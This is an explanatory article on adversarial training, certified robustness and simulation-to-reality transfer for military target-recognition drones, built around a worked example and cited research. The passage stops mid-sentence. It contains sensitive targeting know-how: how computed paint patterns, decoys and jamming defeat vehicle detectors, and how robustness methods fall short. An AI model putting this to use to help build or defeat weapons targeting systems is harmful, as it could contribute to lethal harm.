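# Adversarial Training and Simulation-to-Reality Transfer in Defence AI

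## Why defence AI is trained in simulation and against adversaries

Armed forces use machine learning to find targets in imagery, guide drones and, in experiments, fly combat aircraft. These systems learn from data, but combat recordings are scarce and dangerous to make, and the people in them have strong reasons to deceive observers. Developers use two families of methods to address these problems. Transfer learning uses what a system learned on one task or kind of data, often simulated, to improve its performance on another, such as real camera images. Adversarial learning trains a system against inputs or opponents that developers or algorithms have chosen to make it fail.

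A small drone can illustrate most of the ideas. It must recognise one type of armoured vehicle in its camera image and then follow it. Its developers have trained it almost entirely in a simulator.

### How a model learns from data

The part of the drone that recognises vehicles is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). The developers gather pictures and attach a label to each, recording whether the vehicle is there and where. A training algorithm passes the pictures through the network, measures how far the answers lie from the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. For n pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average penalty

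$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one.

The formula uses only those n pictures. A network that does well on them will usually do well on new pictures from the same source. The training distribution is the full range of inputs from which the training set is sampled, together with how often each kind occurs. The test distribution is the equivalent for the inputs on which the model is later evaluated or used. Statistics can help predict performance on new inputs when the two distributions match, but a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance when they differ. This mismatch is the first way the drone could fail. If every training picture shows the vehicle on dry ground in summer, we don't know what the network will output for the same vehicle under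 snow.

Engineers call such systems brittle, meaning that they work very well within certain bounds and break easily outside them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that even on data from their own training distribution, the most celebrated AI systems fail orders of magnitude too often by the standards of safety-critical engineering.

An experimental US Air Force target recogniser performed poorly on data unlike its training data. Developers trained it on data from a sensor used to find a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but gave a confidence figure of 90 per cent. His summary comes without a count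 of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not isolate the cause. The false confidence is more troubling than the low accuracy, because a drone operator who sees "90 per cent" on a screen has no cue to check the result.

### The shortage of combat data

A car company can fill such a gap in its data by sending out more camera cars, but armed forces often cannot get close enough to a Russian or Chinese missile launcher to photograph it from all sides. They may have many overhead images and almost none from other angles. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how few images researchers work with outside classified projects. The team at TNO, a Dutch research institute, had 959 real photographs of 15 types of military vehicle,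 all from the web. They trained their detector on 8 or 24 of these per type and added images from an image generator to cover some of the shortfall.

Part of the shortage is organisational. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a survey of US Department of Defense personnel. Only 13 per cent of those on active duty said their agency had the systems to label data effectively, and 65 per cent said warfighters spend more time looking for the right data than using it. Unlabelled drone video is of little use for the kind of training described above.

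Ukraine is the main exception, with more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames held by Avengers AI Labs, a defence ministry platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The frames show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, and come mainly from the army's battle-management system. Ukraine has begun to share them with allies, but it removes identifying details, delays their release to protect soldiers still in the field, and does not let British companies download the set. Most countries have nothing comparable, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. But the frames cover only one war, with its own vehicles, landscapes and cameras. A force that expects to fight over water or jungle would still need its models to work outside the training distribution.

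### Learning in a simulator

A simulator is a program that takes the current state of the drone and its surroundings, together with the latest command, and computes the next state and what the sensors would register. The record of a run can serve as training data, and nobody has to label it by hand because the program itself placed the vehicle in the scene.

Simulators matter even more for the drone's second task, following the vehicle. Nobody can label the correct steering command for each instant, since a command is good or bad only through what it leads to. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. The developers write a reward, perhaps one point for every moment in which the vehicle stays near the centre of the picture and a large deduction for hitting a tree. An algorithm then searches for the policy that collects the most reward. A policy is the rule, here another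 neural network, that turns what the drone observes into actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the score of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $M$ in a form that simplifies to

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time t, $a_t$ the action that the policy selects, R the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs.

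An untrained policy issues nearly random commands, so most of its first trials end in crashes. A simulated crash damages no hardware, and modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. Fortune (2024) reported that the software of the X-62A, an American experimental fighter, trained on millions of simulated data points before it flew.

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the physics, sensors and behaviour of the real setting. Smaller time steps and finer surfaces increase fidelity but take longer to compute. For military platforms, training in high-fidelity simulators takes months and sometimes years, according to *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

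### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the difference between two scores of the same policy, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. They distinguish this gap from the difference between the two environments, which no simulator can remove, but a policy that tolerates that difference will still transfer. A small gap means little without the real-world score, because a drone that loses its target vehicle every time, both in simulation and outdoors, has a gap of zero.

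*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between simulation and reality into perception, planning and control, and a drone can fail at each.

Many fast simulators render scenes as an ideal pinhole camera would record them. A real lens flares when it points towards the sun, and a sensor that reads out its rows one after another bends the outline of anything moving quickly. A perception network, which interprets sensor data, may miss a fast-moving vehicle if its training images contained no bent outlines.

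Planning is choosing what to do. In the simulator, the vehicle keeps to the road at a steady speed, so the policy can learn to fly ahead to where the vehicle should be. If a real driver stops under a bridge to check a tyre, the drone flies on over an empty road.

Control is the execution of the chosen action. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded thrust at once, while real motors lag and lose thrust as the battery voltage drops under load. A policy trained on perfect motors may learn to make sharp, rapid corrections, which the real drone performs too late, so it begins to oscillate. More generally, reinforcement learning finds whatever earns reward in the simulator, so a policy can exploit the simulator's errors as readily as its accurate physics.

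These failures compound one another. A late correction tilts the camera, which blurs the picture, and the blurred picture gives a wrong position for the next plan. Testing each part separately would miss this feedback loop.

Researchers disagree about how much improving simulators can help. Noorani and colleagues, describing the DARPA programme, argue that higher fidelity will not be enough and takes too long to achieve for an air force that plans its missions in 24-hour cycles. DARPA instead trains on many crude and varied simulators, expecting that a policy that works in all of them will also work in reality. The 2025 paper presents this as a hypothesis to be tested through competitions. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first improving the simulator as far as is practical, then training the policy to withstand the remaining differences from reality.

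### Accidental and deliberate change

Even without an adversary, weather, a replacement camera or unfamiliar terrain can move a drone's inputs away from its training distribution. DARPA gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where almost everything in view is different.

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe an older version of the software.

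Opponents deliberately change what a model sees. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not a measured rate. Most camouflage was designed to fool human eyes, so it is a milder problem than an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. For the drone, this might be a paint pattern, computed using a similar network, that makes the model classify an armoured vehicle as a lorry.

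Changes that happen by chance and changes made by an enemy need different remedies. Suppose the drone's network misses the vehicle under one paint pattern in a thousand. If patterns vary by chance, the miss rate is 0.1 per cent, which is hardly worth fixing. But if the enemy finds that one pattern, it will paint every vehicle that way, and the miss rate will be 100 per cent. For chance changes, it therefore makes sense to widen the training data and judge the system by its average performance over the conditions it will probably meet. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, and domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to its new setting, both take this approach. The average is the wrong measure against an opponent, so adversarial training searches for the worst alterations within a stated limit and trains the model on those.

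Some cases, such as smoke, are hard to classify as purely environmental or purely adversarial. Smoke from a burning barn and smoke from a grenade launcher may look identical to a drone's camera, so footage of barn smoke will help train the drone to handle grenade smoke. But grenade smoke appears exactly when the drone has found its target, and that timing can't be predicted from weather records.

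Any defence against deliberate change depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the drone, the attacker might be a vehicle crew who know that a camera is watching but have no copy of the network, can alter the paint, netting and panels on the hull, and want the vehicle to pass for a lorry. Training against that attacker does nothing to protect the drone from one who jams satellite navigation. Livingstone reports that jamming is common enough in Ukraine that Britain's defence ministry is asking companies for systems that keep working without satellite navigation.

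Adversaries can also exploit the drone's planning. A driver might learn, for example, that the drone loses vehicles that double back. DARPA concedes that it is often impossible to model an adversary precisely. One response is to train a second agent as an opponent that is rewarded when the first agent fails.

None of this makes a system immune to attack. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), recommends robust models and combining several data sources because these increase the resources an attack requires. On that view, a defence is worth having if the enemy lacks the resources to beat it.

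### What each kind of evidence can show

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) warns that failures of autonomous systems in war will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". If so, no single test is enough to clear the drone for use, and the kind of evidence behind a claim that it works matters.

A mathematical proof can establish that no change within a stated limit, such as a shift of up to 2 per cent in the brightness of each pixel, will alter the network's answer for a given picture. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of. It does not cover mud on a vehicle's hull, which changes the pixels by far more.

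A benchmark score comes from running different models on the same inputs under the same attack. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, and they are the best way to compare methods. However, a score is only an upper bound on a model's security, because a stronger attack may lower it.

Tests with physical objects show whether an attack that works in an image file still works when painted on a panel and viewed by a real camera from a changing distance. These tests are slow and expensive, so they tend to cover a few objects at one site in one week's weather.

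In a flight test, perception, planning and control have to work together under real flight conditions, which can expose feedback between them that separate tests miss. But the organisers still choose the airspace and the rules, and the opponent usually flies for the same air force.

Only operational use tests a system against an enemy who is really trying to defeat it, but the resulting figures are the hardest to check. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its battlefield data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Calculating that percentage requires knowing how many targets there were, and the count leaves out any vehicle that both the software and the soldiers missed.

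## How adversarial training works and what it guarantees

Developers must write down which alterations an enemy could make before adversarial training can search for the worst ones. This list is called the perturbation set, and the training covers nothing outside it.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the notation of the previous section, with $S$ for the perturbation set and $\delta$ for a single alteration, training looks for

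$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the alteration that gives a fixed network the highest penalty. The developer solves the minimum outside by finding parameters that keep this worst-case penalty as low as possible on average.

In most research, $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that alters each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A common limit for small colour photographs is 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, a change people barely notice. Other work limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

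If the inner maximum is close to zero for a picture, no alteration in $S$ can fool the network on it. But no computer can find that maximum by trying every alteration, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to 8 levels either way, there are $17^{3072}$ possible versions.

### The training loop

Algorithms search for bad alterations with the gradient of the penalty, a list with one number per pixel value that gives the change in the penalty if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

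$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the penalty. This takes just one extra pass through the network, but finds the true worst case only if the gradient keeps the same signs all the way to the limit.

Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes:

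1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each one to a random point within 8 levels of the original.
2. Compute the gradient for each picture and move every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the penalty.
3. Pull any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the penalty on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
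6. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

By Danskin's theorem, adjusting the parameters against the worst alteration also lowers the maximum penalty when the function is smooth. The theorem is the justification for step 5, but it does not strictly apply because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial penalty fell steadily during training.

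Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with seven attack steps per update takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, but also cites faster algorithms that add little to ordinary training time. With a tenfold slowdown, a network that normally trains overnight would take most of a week.

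Training only on the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes less compute but fails when $\varepsilon$ is large. The attack produces such a narrow range of alterations that the network overfits to them, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

Projected gradient descent could also miss more damaging changes to a picture. To check, the same team restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The final penalties clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectures that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better, but concedes that isolated points with higher penalties may exist. Adversarial training therefore gives good grounds for confidence in a network, but does not prove that it is robust.

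Adversarial training can also require a larger network than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some gave the same answer for every picture, though the same networks learned the task normally from unaltered pictures. This is a problem for small drones, whose onboard computers limit the size of the network they can run.

### Why robust models drop weak features

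The effect of the objective is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a vehicle detector reduces each picture to three measurements between 0 and 1, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and adds the results. A positive total means "armoured vehicle" and a negative one "lorry". For an armoured vehicle that measures (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the score is

$$2(0.6) - 1(0.5) + 0.5(0.4) = 0.9.$$

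If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.3, the best attack lowers the first and third and raises the second. This gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and a score of −0.15, which flips the decision. The score has fallen by 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05, the limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A second detector, with weights (1.5, 0, 0), gives the unaltered picture of the vehicle the same score of 0.9. The attacker can lower this score by only 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so it stays positive.

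Random changes are much less dangerous than chosen ones. If each measurement moved by 0.3 up or down at random, only one of the eight combinations would flip the first detector. With thousands of pixels, random changes would practically never all line up, while the combined effect of an attacker's changes grows with every pixel added. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean images and 99 per cent when each pixel could move by a quarter of the full range. In a separate test on all ten digits, they trained one neural network on random noise and another on fast-gradient examples. Under the fast-gradient attack, the noise-trained network was wrong 86 per cent of the time and the network trained on fast-gradient examples 18 per cent.

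The same arithmetic explains how adversarial training treats weak evidence. Suppose the third measurement leans towards the correct class by only 0.1 on average. Each unit of weight on it then adds 0.1 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.3. Ordinary training keeps the measurement because a hundred like it can be very accurate together, whereas adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Adversarial training keeps a measurement that leans by 0.6, since each unit of weight on it still adds 0.3 after the worst attack.

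The example applies only partly to deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly near any given picture, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its fast-gradient version and found that the line crossed many separate linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did. Small changes still add up in a deep network, but we can't use the sum of its weights to calculate how far its score can fall.

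### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models may do worse on ordinary pictures if they discard weak clues. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for some data.

Their artificial data has two classes, which we can call tanks and lorries. One strong feature points to the correct class 95 per cent of the time. There are many weak features, each a random number that leans towards the correct class by a small amount $\eta$ on average. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ = 0.03, the mean of these features points to the correct class more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each lean from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the mean is then right less than 1 per cent of the time.

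No classifier can be both 99 per cent accurate on clean data and robust to this attack. After the attack, a typical tank looks exactly like a lorry whose strong feature is wrong. Such lorries make up 5 per cent of all real lorries, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can misjudge at most a fifth of them. It must therefore also label at least four-fifths of the attacked tanks as lorries. The theorem limits its robust accuracy to 19 per cent at most. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the data distribution.

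Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES, that lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed alteration could push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term:

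$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the answers for the clean and the altered picture, and $\beta$ (the paper's $1/\lambda$) sets its weight. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91 to 82 per cent and robust accuracy rose from 27 to 51 per cent.

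The second term doesn't use the label $y$, so training can also use unlabelled pictures. That could suit armed forces with plenty of drone video and few people to annotate it.

TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, according to work by Li and colleagues cited in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher. The gradients then stop pointing towards damaging alterations, so a gradient attack fails even though such alterations exist, and the model looks safer than it is.

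### Whether the cost is unavoidable

In the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real pictures also overlap. For each of four image benchmarks, they measured the smallest distance between any two training pictures from different classes, defining distance as the largest difference at any one pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest pair in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. Once they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures, the smallest distance on every benchmark was at least three times the attack limit.

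A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the gap between classes is more than twice the limit on changes to a picture. It picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the new picture. If the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a change smaller than $r$ cannot bring a picture closer to the wrong class than to its own. This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible picture in each class.

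Real training methods fall well short of it. Yang and colleagues blame poor generalisation, meaning that the networks do far better on their training pictures than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.8 per cent clean accuracy on the training pictures and 83.5 per cent on new ones, a gap of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 for ordinary training. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, both clean and robust accuracy improved on pictures of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by nearly 2 points and robust accuracy fell by less than half a point.

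Both theorems are correct, but they describe different data. Measurements on curated benchmarks support Yang and colleagues, although a finite sample cannot prove that no closer pair exists. A drone's images of different vehicles could be closer together, because at long range a tank and a lorry may each fill only a few dozen pixels, and haze can remove most of the difference between them. Developers could check by repeating the distance measurement on their own images at the ranges they expect, although with only a few dozen images per vehicle they would probably miss the closest pairs.

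Other explanations focus on the models. Nakkiran proposes that robust classification needs a more complex model than ordinary classification, so accuracy falls when the model is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses this view, which fits the failure of Mądry and colleagues' small networks. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) rejects the explanation based on overlapping classes, but questions whether a network can represent the true boundary, because useful features may exist only in parts of the input space.

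Theory has not resolved the trade-off between robustness and performance on clean data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of artificial data, adversarial training causes a fixed loss of clean performance even with unlimited data, except in a special case. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle in practice.

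Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training pictures, because the altered copies worked as extra data. The benefit was clearest for handwritten digits and weaker for photographs, and with larger training sets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy instead. The same effect might help with recognising rare military vehicles, but the experiments did not include any.

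### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof, which covers changes of limited Euclidean length. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, feed it many copies of the same picture with different random noise added, and return the answer it gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel value. If the most common answer has probability at least $p$, where $p$ is greater than one half, no change shorter than

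$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original and one around the altered version. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap heavily, so a classifier that answers "tank" on 90 per cent of the first cloud must still do so on much of the second. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the alteration. An alteration of length 0.4 then lowers the share from 90 to about 68 per cent, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to half, at which point the majority answer can change.

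For a linear model the certificate is exact, because the radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the three-measurement example this distance is 0.9 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, which gives 0.39 for the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and 0.60 for (1.5, 0, 0). A change of 0.3 in all three measurements has length 0.52, so it can flip the first detector's decision but not the second's, as before.

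The method doesn't require any knowledge of the network's internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that developers can therefore apply it to any classifier without modification. But most classifiers handle noisy pictures badly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that the smoothed version then tends to perform poorly. So developers usually train the base network on noisy pictures first.

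More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent. At a radius of 3, they certified 12 per cent, and clean accuracy dropped to 44 per cent.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The algorithm estimates it from random samples and uses a cautious lower bound, so there is a small chance, which the developers set in advance, that a certificate is wrong. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the sampling usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per picture. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 passes per frame would mean 300,000 passes every second. Lin and colleagues claim that their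 method runs up to 494 times faster on two small computers of the kind a drone might carry.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a researcher at Australia's defence science organisation, gives the example of a classifier that assigns every picture to the same class with a constant probability of 0.75. Every answer gets a certificate, but most of the answers are wrong. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if the network misclassifies it consistently under noise. Because an attacker can learn from a certificate the minimum distance to a change of class, the paper advises showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

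### Repainted vehicles, decoys and jamming

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with what a vehicle crew can do with paint. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 163 levels (out of 255) in a single value, or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 values. If the vehicle covers 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 values, the certificate covers a change of just under 2 levels in every value. New paint that shifts every value by 50 levels produces a Euclidean distance of about 17, more than 26 times the certified radius. The 50-level shift also far exceeds the 8-level limit common in adversarial training. The network may still recognise the repainted vehicle, but neither guarantee applies.

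Simple movement can also exceed the limits. Shifting the camera by one pixel moves every sharp edge in the picture, which changes many pixel values a lot even though the scene is the same. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

The objective does not require small pixel changes. A developer could define $S$ as every paint scheme a crew could apply with six available colours, use a simulator to draw each scheme on the hull, and search for the one that fools the network most. The training would then address the threat directly, but only as far as the simulator reproduces real paint under real light, which developers can test with printed patches and painted panels. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites certificates that other researchers have built for patches and for image transformations. Patch certificates usually apply only when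 the attacker covers a limited area, which excludes a full repaint.

Widening the set of attacks creates other difficulties. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they scored each model by its worst result, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models that did better on average.

Decoys pose a different problem, because the objective assumes that the correct label stays the same after every alteration. An inflatable tank is a separate object whose correct label is "decoy". If its picture differs from that of a real tank by no more than 16 levels at any pixel, some picture in between lies within 8 levels of both. No classifier can label that in-between picture correctly for both objects, so none can be robust to changes of 8 levels around each. The existence proof by Yang and colleagues requires the classes to be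 far apart, and a decoy maker tries to bring them closer together. Adversarial training could even make decoys harder to detect by teaching the classifier to ignore faint clues, such as a slightly wrong texture, that distinguish them from real tanks. Smoothing would not help either, because a convincing decoy could well receive a certificate for the label "tank".

Jamming may leave the camera image unchanged, so it requires a different perturbation set. Developers could include the drone's satellite-navigation position among the network's inputs and let the simulated attacker shift it by up to 200 metres. That would prepare the drone for moderate spoofing, in which false signals give it a wrong position. When jamming cuts off the signal, the network has no satellite position to correct, so the drone needs another way to navigate, such as matching its camera image to a map.

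Jammers and drivers can also react to what the drone does, so the harm depends on the timing and order of their actions. A limit on how far a single input can change does not account for timing or order, which is one reason developers train policies against learned opponents.

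## How transfer from simulation works and what theory promises

Most differences between the drone's simulator and the real world are not caused by an enemy. Developers use five main methods to make a system trained in simulation work in the real world. They use fine-tuning and domain adaptation mostly for the network that recognises vehicles, and system identification, domain randomisation and adaptation during use mostly for the policy that flies the drone.

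### Fine-tuning on a little real data

Suppose the developers have 100,000 labelled simulated pictures and 24 real ones. In a single mixed training set, the real pictures would make up 0.024 per cent of the data and would hardly affect the result. In fine-tuning, the developers first train the network on the simulated pictures, then continue training it on the real ones alone. They take small steps and stop early. They often freeze the first layers of the network, which respond to edges and textures, and train only the later ones.

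The caution is necessary because a network with millions of parameters can memorise 24 pictures. If they all show the vehicle on grass, the network may treat grass as evidence for the vehicle and lose what it learned about snow in simulation. Developers can detect this only by testing the network on real pictures kept out of training, which leaves fewer pictures to train on.

Policies can also keep learning on the real machine, but each trial requires a flight and may destroy the drone. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), some robot policies needed this fine-tuning, while others worked on real hardware without it, which is called zero-shot transfer. Better simulated data can reduce the need for real data. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a robot-grasping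 project that needed far fewer real samples after combining randomised simulation with an image-generating network.

### Domain-adversarial networks

Fine-tuning the vehicle detector requires labels for the real pictures. Domain adaptation usually needs only labelled pictures from the source domain, here the simulator, and unlabelled pictures from the target domain, here the real camera. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents one of the best-known methods. It tries to make internal features look the same for simulated and real pictures, so that a rule learned on simulated features has a better chance of working on real ones.

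The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers, the features. A label predictor takes the features and answers "armoured vehicle" or "lorry". A domain classifier takes the same features and answers "simulated" or "real". One round of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled simulated pictures and a batch of unlabelled real ones, and compute the features of both.
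2. Run the label predictor on the simulated features and compute its penalty, $L_y$.
3. Run the domain classifier on all the features and compute its penalty, $L_d$. Nobody has to label anything for this, because the developers know which pictures came from the simulator.
4. Adjust the label predictor to lower $L_y$ and the domain classifier to lower $L_d$.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and *raise* $L_d$.

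Step 5 relies on a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. When features pass forward through this layer, nothing happens to them. When the gradient passes back, the layer flips its sign. With step size $\mu$ and a weight $\alpha$ on the domain penalty, the extractor's parameters change by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

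If raising a parameter by one unit would add 0.3 to the label penalty and 0.5 to the domain penalty, ordinary training on both tasks would lower it. With the reversal and $\alpha = 1$, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the parameter. The label predictor gets slightly worse on simulated pictures, and the domain classifier loses more of the evidence it was using. After training, the developers discard the domain classifier and keep the other two parts.

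The whole procedure looks for

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\big[L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \alpha\, L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big],$$

where $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the label predictor and the domain classifier. This is adversarial learning, with the same min-max shape as adversarial training, but it serves transfer and not defence. In adversarial training the maximum runs over alterations to a picture. Here it runs over the parameters of a second classifier, and nobody alters the pictures at all. There is no perturbation set, so a network that has adapted well to real images could still fail against a computed paint pattern.

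Ganin and colleagues illustrated the effect with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network learned the original crescents but misplaced part of the boundary for the rotated ones, while the domain-adversarial network classified both sets perfectly.

Military researchers have tried the approach on network intrusion detection, where labelled attacks are scarce. DAIS's *Adversarial Domain Adaptation Learning for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Based Military Solutions* describes a method from Purdue University and IBM that outperformed both fine-tuning and training without transfer in two test cases. Other applications may need further experiments, according to the paper, and intrusion records have little in common with drone video.

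### A ceiling on the error in the real world

The theory behind these networks comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who asked how badly a classifier can do in the target domain if developers know its error only in the source domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate their bound. Leaving out a term for the limited number of pictures, it is

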